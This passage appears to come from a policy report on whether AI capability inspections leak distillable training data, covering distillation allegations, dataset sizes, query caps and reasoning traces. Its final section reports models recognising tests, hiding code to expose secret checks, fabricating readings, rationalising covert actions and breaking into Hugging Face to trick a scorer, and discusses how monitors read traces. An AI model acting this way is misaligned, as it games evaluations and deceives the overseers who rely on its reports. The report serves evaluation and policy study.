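Some of the evidence does not depend on American accusers. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, published in The Straits Times, reports the findings of a November 2026 Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In the papers, the people who trained the models describe what they did.

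In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had a smaller OpenAI model translate the answers, then trained a Qwen model with 72 billion weights on 10,750 examples in two languages. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they then scored and refined for smaller Qwen models. A February 2026 paper, partly from the food-delivery company Meituan, described using GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate several AI agents on programming problems.

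A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can then train on it as often as it likes. Reuters also found that, in its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry but does not tell companies to distil American models. This fits the agencies' cautious word "awareness" better than it fits a state-run programme.

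The review confirms that Chinese developers train on the output of American models and consider it worthwhile, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. The datasets that researchers describe publicly contain thousands of examples, while the alleged covert collection runs to millions.

### China's reply

The Chinese Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory the next day, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). Its spokesperson called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that model companies use worldwide. The spokesperson said that American companies distil Chinese models extensively and that Washington was therefore applying a double standard. The ministry also objected to the geographical restrictions in American user agreements and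 threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. None of the six companies responded immediately to Bloomberg, according to Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026).

The complaint about double standards has some basis. The American developer Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its model Inkling, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investor Sequoia Capital. American companies also copy each other. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026).

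SCSP replies that the difference is authorization. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude without permission, and the accused companies allegedly used false accounts to get around its controls. Authorization matters in law and in trade disputes, but it doesn't affect how much a student model learns from the answers. In an inspection, the inspecting state would still hold the answers afterwards, even though the owner had consented to the queries.

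US and Chinese officials had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters, US Commerce Department officials warned that some of the collection could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

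### How much of the gap distillation explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. But two people who know the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Helen Toner, who heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, told the Senate in April 2026 that the evidence of distillation was strong but that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor (Toner, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). She added that it cannot steal a model wholesale. Kratsios likewise conceded in his memo that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting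 industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

One way to test the official's claim is to compare the dates of the alleged campaigns with the size of the gap. SCSP estimated the gap by eye from a chart by Epoch AI, a research group that combines more than 50 tests into one index. The best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023 and by about 3 in January 2025, when R1 was released. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about 9. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

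Most of the catching up therefore happened before the period of documented large campaigns, and the gap widened during that period's first year. This is evidence against distillation as the main cause, but it is not decisive, because earlier copying may have gone unnoticed and the gap might have widened more without distillation. Some of the catching up may also be only apparent. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert's essay on the Anthropic figures, notes that Chinese developers approach benchmarks differently, which makes them look a little closer than they are. SCSP itself writes that "convergence does not establish causation".

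Lambert also converted Anthropic's counts into tokens. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion for the three companies, mostly MiniMax's. That is many times the 20 billion tokens in one fine-tuning dataset his own team had built, and he thought it was enough to improve a model meaningfully. He considered DeepSeek's share negligible. On his assumption it comes to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and probably less, because requests to grade an answer tend to be shorter than coding sessions.

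*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, draws a stronger conclusion from the same estimate. It compares the total with the 6.4 billion tokens that, on Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, and states that the extracted text would exceed this by orders of magnitude even if the three companies had split it. An equal split would give each company between 8 and 21 times R1's dataset, which is about one order of magnitude. The actual split was far from equal, and DeepSeek's share was smaller than R1's dataset.

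A second argument is that distillation matters less in the way developers now train reasoning models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other companies' models. He says that developers use distilled text mainly to get a model started on difficult problems, and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, where another model's answers are of no use. He points out that DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without borrowed examples to start from. It was less efficient and behaved a little oddly, but it worked. Lambert agrees that distillation matters less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, and adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

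Beren's argument is right about answers but doesn't fully account for the rest of the process. He says himself that the hard parts of reinforcement learning include building varied tasks and scoring attempts reliably, and a teacher model can help with both. Anthropic says some of the collection was meant to generate tens of thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. Lambert considers those samples too few to have mattered much. That is plausible for DeepSeek, but nobody outside the companies knows what MiniMax or Alibaba did with millions of exchanges.

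Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the only independent attempt to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined. On a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5%. Of the models that DeepSeek openly distilled from it, one with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. From this and a few other cases, Epoch concludes that distillation probably reduces the computing power needed by several times, but not by enough to close the tenfold gap. It calls the evidence patchy and the conclusion a weak guess.

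A threefold saving, if that is what "several" means, would cover about half of a tenfold gap, because savings multiply and another of about threefold would cover the rest. Distillation could then be the largest single reason Chinese companies keep up, while leaving much of their progress unexplained. Epoch finds it more convincing than the other two explanations it considers, faster innovation and the copying of published methods. Epoch's view is closer than Toner's to the US official's, but it falls far short of calling distillation the core of Chinese AI. There is also direct evidence for other causes. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described Chinese companies' own engineering advances, including ways of storing weights with fewer digits so that models run on less hardware.

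According to CNAS's analysts, a better measurement would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and only the developers have the model and the data. Doing this at full scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles, which may mean that coding and science are easier to distil, or only that Chinese companies use their limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for. The analysts therefore rely on the companies' behaviour, arguing that firms in a fiercely competitive market would not keep paying for these campaigns if the campaigns didn't work.

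That is a good reason to think the answers are worth more than they cost, but they may cost very little. Beren says that Chinese developers, like his own company, probably choose models over human experts because models are far cheaper, and that China has plenty of experts who could write the same material. CNAS's analysts see China's underdeveloped industry for expert-written data as a sign of dependence, but Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the industry would grow quickly if developers needed it. On that view, losing access to American models would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies that have their own data.

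## How an evaluation's query volume compares with a distillation dataset

A single inspection would produce far fewer than the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's accusations. But researchers have improved a model a good deal with about 1,000 training examples, and a serious evaluation can produce more rollouts than that within hours. Whether those rollouts are enough to train a rival's model depends on how much of their text the tested model wrote and what the rival could learn from it.

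### What one evaluation produces

An AI agent is a model connected to software, often called a scaffold, that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models as agents on nine sets of tasks in programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. They recorded 21,730 rollouts and over 2.5 billion tokens, at a cost of about $40,000. The average per model was about 2,400 rollouts, 280 million tokens and $4,400.

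Other tests are similar in size. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 programming problems four times each, or 2,000 rollouts per model. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks for agents working at a computer's command line and allows five attempts at each, or 445 rollouts. METR, an American organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, has a suite of 228 tasks, which would take about 1,400 rollouts at six attempts each. An inspecting state might want many more. If B insisted on 300 attempts at each of its fifty practice networks, to rule out a success rate as low as 1% on any of them, it would need 15,000 rollouts.

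The token count is much less informative than the rollout count, because most of those tokens are input. A model has no memory between calls, so the software sends it the whole conversation again with each call. Bai and colleagues found that this repeated input accounts for most of the cost of coding agents, which used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about a programming problem.

Suppose that a rollout begins with 2,000 tokens of instructions and takes 50 calls. In each call the model writes 200 tokens and its tools return 800. The model writes 10,000 tokens in all, but the conversation grows by 1,000 tokens per call, so the model reads

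50 × 2,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 1,325,000 tokens

which is 132 times as many as it writes. Only 51,000 of the tokens it reads are new, and the other 96% are repeats.

Real agents come close to these proportions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents repairing software bugs, found that the provider had already processed and stored 96% of the text the agents read. A model rereads what it wrote in one call as new text in the next, so it can't have written much more than the remaining 4%, unless the software discards some of its reasoning between calls. If models wrote between 1% and 4% of the leaderboard's tokens, each produced about 3 to 11 million tokens.

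The true figure may be higher, because the leaderboard's cost seems too high for its token total. It spent $40,000 on 2.5 billion tokens, or $16 per million. Claude Opus 4.1, by far the most expensive of the nine models, cost $15 per million tokens read, and GPT-5 cost $1.25. Perhaps the logs count text only once, even when a model rereads it. If so, and if each model wrote 19% of its distinct tokens, as in the example above (10,000 of 52,000), each would have written about 50 million. The published figures don't allow a narrower range than 3 to 50 million tokens.

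Longer tasks can yield as much output from very few rollouts. If B allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at a large practice network, ten attempts would use a billion tokens, and the model would write 10 million of them if its output made up 1% of the total.

Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, so any developer can already train on the work of these nine models without an inspection.

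### How small a useful training set can be

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to turn an ordinary chat model into a reasoning model. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and collected a reasoning trace and answer for each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. From these they chose 1,000 examples that were difficult, varied in subject and cleanly formatted, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights.

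Training raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 problems for strong secondary-school students, from 26.7% to 50.0%. When the software also made the model keep working after it tried to stop, the score reached 56.7%, close to the teacher model's 60.0%. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors, so a shortage of chips would not have prevented it.

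*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used only 817 problems, with solutions written partly by people and partly by models. Training on them raised the same Qwen model's score on the same examination from 16.5% to 57.1%. The starting score was lower than in Muennighoff's experiment, at least partly because Ye's team averaged 16 attempts at each problem, while Muennighoff's scored a single attempt made without random sampling. A difference of a few points between papers therefore means little, but both gains are too large for the difference in scoring to explain. An older Qwen model of the same size reached only 10.0% after the same training, as one would expect if the examples mostly draw out what a model already knows.

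Larger datasets are not always better. Ye and colleagues also trained their student on OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of 114,000 examples with solutions by DeepSeek's R1, and it scored 50.2%, lower than when they trained it on their own 817 examples. They were comparing their dataset with a competing one, but Muennighoff and colleagues found something similar within their own data. Their student scored 53.3% when trained on all 59,000 examples, one more problem out of 30 than when trained on the 1,000 they had selected, and the training took 394 processor-hours instead of 7.

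Dataset size still matters somewhat. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distill R1 into a Qwen model of the same size, which Muennighoff and colleagues list at 72.6%. They leave open whether anyone could match that with 1,000. In *Beyond Scaling Law*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), a team at the Chinese telecommunications companies ZTE and China Mobile, started from the same distilled model, which they measured at 65.6%. After they trained it on 965 more examples, mostly multiple solutions to each of a small set of hard questions, it scored 81.9%. It surpassed its teacher, QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, which scored 76.3%, partly because the student had already learned from R1.

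### The two sides in one table

The last column compares each collection with the 2,400 rollouts of an average model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

| Collection | Size | Teacher | Student | Student's AIME 2024 score, before and after | Size relative to one leaderboard evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, average per model (Kapoor and colleagues) | 2,400 rollouts | – | – | – | 1 |
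| Programming problems, per model (Bai and colleagues) | 2,000 rollouts | – | – | – | 0.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, per agent | 445 rollouts | – | – | – | 0.2 |
| LIMO (Ye and colleagues) | 817 examples | People and several models | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.5% → 57.1% | 0.3 |
| Several solutions per hard question (Wu and colleagues) | 965 examples | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 65.6% → 81.9% | 0.4 |
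| s1 (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 1,000 examples | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% → 50.0% | 0.4 |
| OpenThoughts-114k, as tested by Ye and colleagues | 114,000 examples | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.5% → 50.2% | 47 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, as listed by Muennighoff and colleagues | 800,000 examples | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen model with 32 billion weights | Not given → 72.6% | 330 |

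By count, one evaluation is more than twice the size of the three small training sets and about a fiftieth of the size of OpenThoughts. These ratios are rough because an example is one question with one worked solution, while a rollout may contain dozens of short messages with results from a computer in between. Anthropic counts exchanges, each of which is a single call and its reply. At 50 calls per rollout, 2,400 rollouts make 120,000 exchanges, which is close to the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and less than 1% of the total for the three companies.

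Counting tokens avoids some of this confusion. Ye and colleagues trained LIMO on at most 16,384 tokens per example, so their whole dataset can't exceed 13.4 million tokens, which is within the range of 3 to 50 million for one evaluation. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 billion tokens for the fine-tuning of R1, more than 100 times as much as one evaluation yields. One evaluation could therefore supply a dataset the size of LIMO's, but not one the size of R1's.

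Dataset sizes also understate how much the researchers collected. The s1 dataset has 1,000 examples, but an owner watching the traffic would have seen more than 59,000 questions. Much of the student's gain came from how the examples were selected. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 at random from the same pool, the student scored 36.7%, a gain of 10 points instead of 23. A rival with a limited number of queries would have to select its questions before asking them, for instance by dropping those its own model can already answer. Ye's team did much of this, starting with tens of millions of problems and using a small model to discard the easy ones.

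### Repeated attempts and failures

An evaluator often runs the same task many times, and 300 solutions to one problem might seem worth little more to a dataset than a single solution. Wu and colleagues tested a milder case, with about four solutions per question. They began with 1,000 questions and one solution to each by QwQ-32B, and removed the wrong solutions, which left 830. They then kept only the questions their student model found hard, which left 237. They collected further solutions to these questions and chose the ones that differed most from one another, measured by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into another. This brought the set to 965 examples.

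| Training set | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 65.6% | 53.5% |
| 1,000 questions, one solution each | 79.6% | 73.2% |
| 830 questions, correct solutions only | 80.0% | 75.2% |
| 237 hard questions, one solution each | 79.4% | 72.3% |
| The same hard questions, 965 different solutions | 81.9% | 77.3% |

Four different solutions to a hard question were thus worth at least as much as solutions to four questions. The same happened with programming, where adding more solutions to 230 questions raised the score on the hardest problems from 23.1% to 28.4%. However, the researchers picked solutions that were unlike each other and stopped at about four. Their results give no evidence that the hundredth attempt at one task would still teach much, so B's 300 attempts per network would yield far less than 300 times the value of one.

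Many of those attempts would also fail. If A's claim is true and its model can't break into the network, B ends up with hundreds of records of failed attempts. Failures can still have some value as training data. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in s1 to be correct, and Muennighoff's team kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. Removing the wrong answers from Wu's dataset raised the AIME 2024 score by less than half a point. But those students were learning to think for longer and check their work, which a wrong solution can also demonstrate. If the teacher never gets past a particular defence, its attempts can't teach a student how to do so.

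B therefore gets little hacking skill to copy if the evaluation confirms A's claim, but a set of working intrusions if it refutes the claim.

### Whether evaluators pick good training tasks

Evaluators and people who build training sets both want difficult tasks with answers that a program can check. Ye and colleagues compared three sets of 500 problems, easy, intermediate and hard, all with solutions by R1. The student model trained on the hard set scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, and the choice of problems alone accounted for a 16-point gain. The hard problems came from earlier years of the same examination, so part of that gain could reflect familiarity with its style. But the same model also scored highest, 91.2%, on a separate mathematics test that supplied none of its training problems.

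Harder training data helps a student model only up to a point. In *Tailoring the Curriculum*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a student can't absorb reasoning that is much too hard for it and learns little from reasoning that is too easy. They fine-tuned eight small models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on different selections of data and checked which measures predicted the results. Difficulty alone predicted them unreliably. The quality of the reasoning predicted them better, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 would be perfect), and a measure that combined quality and difficulty with the student's ability reached 0.61.

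The best training tasks for B are those that A's model can solve and B's cannot. If B is a few months behind, an evaluator choosing tasks to find the limits of A's model will include many of these.

Raw rollouts are also messier than the solutions in s1 or LIMO. In their logs, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that had looked up the answers to a test online and agents that had written plausible numbers into a program instead of computing them. Some of those rollouts counted as successes, and a student model trained on them would learn to cheat. In two of the task sets, almost every run contained tool-use errors. Bai and colleagues found that about half of the less efficient models' file operations were repeats on the same file. B would have to clean the data, which a state with AI companies could do. Runs in which an agent recovered from its own mistake might be especially useful.

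A greater uncertainty is that the training results above come from exam mathematics and short programming problems. A mathematics solution shows every step in a single text, whereas a network intrusion depends on what the attacked computer sends back and often on specific facts about software that a student model may not know. None of these experiments measured what 1,000 intrusion rollouts would teach a strong model, so they give stronger support to the claim that an evaluation is large enough to matter than to any estimate of the gain in hacking ability.

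### Continuous monitoring

Developers update their models often, so an inspecting state would probably want to repeat its evaluation for each new version, or keep access open and test at any time. If each evaluation produced 2,400 rollouts, monthly evaluations would produce about 29,000 a year. Weekly evaluations would pass the size of the OpenThoughts dataset in about eleven months, and daily ones would reach the 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's distilled model in about the same time.

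These totals overstate the transfer if B runs the same tasks every time, because the new answers would be further attempts at the same problems by a model that has changed only a little. But B has a reason to replace its tasks, since A can train its model on them after the first inspection. The more often B replaces them to guard against this cheating, the more varied and useful its data becomes.

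Unlike a single test, continuous access would also let B adjust its queries as it trains its own model. B could train the model on one week's rollouts, find out where the model still fails, and choose the next week's tasks to fill the gaps. It could also slip its model's attempts into the evaluation for A's model to grade during training.

The owner can avoid much of this growth by agreeing to a yearly limit instead of one for each test. Fifty rollouts a week add up to 2,600 a year, about as many as one full evaluation. B could still use them to detect that something had changed, but fifty would be too few to measure a rare ability well in any one week.

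### What a query cap would cost the evaluator

A cap makes B's measurements less precise, by an amount that is easy to work out. If B gives the model one attempt at each of *n* different tasks and it succeeds at a share *p* of them, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a model that succeeds half the time, the margin of error is 2 percentage points with 2,400 tasks, 6 with 300 and 10 with 100. A cap that cuts the number of rollouts to a quarter doubles the margin.

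How B divides up a cap matters as well. With *m* tasks and *r* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

*V*(tasks)/*m* + *V*(attempts)/(*m* × *r*)

where *V*(tasks) measures how much the success rate differs from task to task and *V*(attempts) measures how much luck there is in each attempt. Repeating attempts reduces only the second term. Suppose that success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so that *V*(tasks) is 1/12 and *V*(attempts) is 1/6. Under a cap of 100 rollouts, one attempt at each of 100 tasks gives a margin of about 10 points, but five attempts at each of 20 tasks gives 15. To estimate an overall score, B should therefore spend a tight cap on different tasks. It needs repeats only if the claim concerns one particular task.

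B can also shorten its evaluation by choosing tasks more carefully. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied how far evaluators could shorten eight sets of agent tasks without changing their conclusions. It proposes keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because a task that nearly every agent passes or fails is little help in comparing two agents. In the statistical model behind the rule, the information from a task is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. This product is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and 0.05 at 5%. The rule removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, which would cut an evaluation of 2,400 rollouts to between about 700 and 1,350.

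The shortened tests ranked agents well. Even when Ndzomga chose the tasks using agents built on one group of scaffolds and tested the choice on agents built on another, the best selection methods put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The shortened tests were much worse at predicting an agent's score on the full set. The share of the variation in scores that they explained fell from 90% in the easiest comparison to 54% in one of the harder ones, and for one set of web-browsing tasks their predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. The method also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty. Ndzomga left one scientific programming set out of the main results because only four of its 65 tasks qualified.

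This difference matters to A and B because the number of rollouts B needs depends on the claim it is checking. If A says that its new model is no better at hacking than the one B tested last year, B needs a ranking, and a cap of a few hundred well-chosen rollouts may be enough. If A says that its model succeeds less than 1% of the time, B needs an absolute number, and no choice of medium-difficulty tasks can replace the 300 straight failures. An owner that wants a low cap would therefore do well to offer a comparative claim.

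The cap protects A less than its size suggests. Ndzomga's rule mostly removes tasks that nearly all agents solve, from which B would learn little, and tasks that nearly all fail, which produce few successes to copy. It keeps the tasks that a capable model solves some of the time, so the shorter evaluation retains much of the useful training material. Small datasets can also produce large gains. Wu's student gained almost 14 of its 16 points on AIME 2024 from 237 examples, fewer than the 300 rollouts B needs to rule out a 1% success rate on a single task.

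A cap of a few thousand rollouts would keep B from building a dataset on the scale of OpenThoughts or DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, and it would reduce the precision of B's measurements by only a few points. But a cap low enough to keep B from collecting a few hundred good examples would also leave it unable to check most claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

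## Reasoning traces: evidence for the evaluator and training data for a rival

A rival that collects only a few hundred good rollouts will usually learn more from them if they include the model's reasoning traces. An evaluator wants the same traces because they are often the best evidence of why a model succeeded or failed. A therefore has good reason to withhold the text that B most needs to check A's claim.

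### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer a twenty-step problem immediately, all twenty steps must fit into the computation for the first few tokens, and usually they don't. Reasoning models write out their steps over thousands of tokens, so they can refer back to each step while working out the next.

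When B fine-tunes a student on answers alone, it trains the student to produce in one step what the teacher worked out gradually. The answers rarely show how the teacher chose its method, what it tried first or how it noticed a mistake. In a network intrusion, the answer might be one command that opened a protected machine. The trace might show that the teacher spotted an outdated program, listed that version's known faults and ruled out two of them. A student could use that procedure on another network, where the command itself would be useless.

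Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured the difference in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. They used DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher because anyone can read its traces. The students were two small chat models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one copy of each on R1's answers to 10,000 questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic, another on the answers with short summaries of the traces, and a third on the answers with the full traces. They tested the copies on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), JEEBench (hard exam questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The table gives the percentage correct.

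| Student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Qwen, LiveCodeBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench | Llama, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 42.1 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 | 44.0 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 45.8 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| Answers and full traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 59.6 | 23.8 | 9.8 |

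Training on answers alone lowered the Qwen student's scores on all three tests and hardly changed the Llama student's scores in mathematics and science. Training on full traces raised Qwen's score by 15 points on JEEBench and Llama's by 17 on MATH500. Qwen gained almost nothing on MATH500, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had already optimised it for that test. In programming, the traces helped Qwen a little, but Llama got worse whatever it trained on. Zhang and colleagues think the mathematical style of the traces is poorly suited to programming.

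The advantage of traces is probably smaller for the agent evaluations B would run, though Zhang and colleagues did not test agents. An exam answer without its trace leaves out nearly all the work, but a rollout in which an agent attacks a network already contains every command and every reply from the machine. A student model can follow those steps even without the reasons for them.

### What evaluators look for in a trace

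A score measures how often the model succeeded, but B also needs to know whether the model was trying and whether it succeeded in the intended way.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than they would in ordinary use. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to its raw traces, and reported that the model reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, gave awareness of being tested as a reason why it could not properly assess whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 behaves as its developers intend, according to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Traces are useful here mainly as a warning that a good result may not carry over to ordinary use, because they do not show what the model would have done if it had not noticed the test.

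A model may also underperform on purpose, which looks from outside like an honest failure. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) tested a stand-in for this, in which a model carried out a secret side task while working on an ordinary one, and a second model, the monitor, tried to catch it. The monitor caught over 50 percentage points more of GPT-5's side tasks when it could read the model's traces. The gain was much smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps partly because METR had only summaries of that model's traces. If so, a summary loses much of what an evaluator needs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also reports that monitoring only a model's actions and outputs works far worse than reading its trace.

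Evaluators also look for cheating. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions that revealed a task's secret checks, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimates the length of task, in a skilled person's working hours, that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if detected cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) if the cheated attempts were left out. METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Because the result changes more than twentyfold depending on how cheating is treated, two states could easily disagree over it, and A would normally want the lower figure.

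An evaluator can find some cheating from a model's actions alone, but the reasoning trace helps to separate deceit from error. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which GPT-5 had to report a refrigerator's temperature and made up a reading from a backup refrigerator that nobody had mentioned. The answer alone could pass for confusion, but Apollo Research found other cases in which GPT-5 made excuses in its reasoning for a covert action and elsewhere recognised the same action as deceptive.

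A trace is still only text that the model writes, and training can change it. If a developer punished a model for admitting bad intentions in its trace, the model might learn to stop admitting them. METR counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoids training against the trace. METR also says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. A trace from A's model that showed no misbehaviour would therefore reassure B only if B also knew something about how A had trained the model.

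### A case in which the traces changed the conclusion

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI first reported that the agents did this to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

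Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating.

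The logs of the break-in could not have established the agents' motives, because agents looking for answers and agents looking for details of the scorer would have searched many of the same places. The agents discussed their plans in messages, which would have revealed part of the motive, but the investigators used the reasoning traces to find out why individual agents had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post under the same title, says that agents most often joined to understand the scorer, while others wanted solutions to particular tasks or credentials. He adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. An evaluator who saw only the actions could hardly have ruled out a more alarming explanation.

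### What providers show their customers

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning traces and showed users a summary instead. The company said it might want to monitor the traces for signs of manipulation, which would work only if the model could write its thoughts in unaltered form. It therefore did not want to train the traces to follow its policies, or to show users the unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage and user experience as factors in its decision.

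Other developers were more open at first. Muennighoff and colleagues built their 1,000-example training set from traces that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking returned, and OpenAI's monitoring study includes Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models that gave access to the full trace. By July 2026, however, none of the three companies returned traces as readable text, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026). The paper says the companies want to protect their intellectual property and limit information leaks. Customers get a summary or nothing. The summaries can be fairly long, and Zhang and colleagues found that those from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a median length of about 590 tokens, roughly a quarter of the length of the trace.

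Developers that publish a model's weights can't hide its traces, because anyone who runs the model sees everything it writes. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K2 Thinking. An American inspection of such a model would reveal no traces that Americans couldn't already produce themselves.

One of OpenAI's reasons, competitive advantage, is an argument against showing traces to a rival in any form. Another, the wish to monitor the traces, is an argument for letting somebody read them but keeping them from customers, since a developer whose customers read the traces has a motive to train the model to write them politely. A rival government reading them might create a worse version of this motive. If A expects B to study every trace, it may train its model to write traces that reveal neither its methods nor its intentions, and B would then lose the evidence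 it asked for.

### Rebuilding a trace from the answer

Hiding the traces protects a model's reasoning only if a rival can't get most of the benefit some other way. Zhang and colleagues tried to reconstruct hidden traces. They took an open reasoning model, whose traces they could read, and used its output to train a second model to write a long trace from a question, an answer and a short summary. They then gave the second model the answers and summaries of a model whose traces they treated as hidden, and trained student models on the reconstructed traces.

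The researchers treated R1's traces as hidden, then compared the rebuilt traces with them. To make the test realistic, they trained the rebuilding model using a much weaker open model, a distilled version of R1 with 1.5 billion weights. The rebuilt traces averaged 4,972 tokens, against 6,131 for the originals. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many tokens two texts share, they scored 52.8, or 49.0 when the rebuilding model saw no summary. A Qwen model with no special training that was asked to write the reasoning scored 35.4, so much of the overlap is what any two discussions of the same problem share. The rebuilt traces scored only 29.7 for shared pairs of neighbouring tokens. They are therefore better described as new solutions that lead to a known answer than as recovered text.

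Inaccuracies in a rebuilt trace matter little for training, and Zhang and colleagues say that accurate reconstruction is beside the point if the student model improves. But an evaluator can't use a rebuilt trace as evidence that A's model recognised the test or held back, because the trace comes from a different model. Hiding the original traces therefore deprives B of this evidence while leaving it some of their training value.

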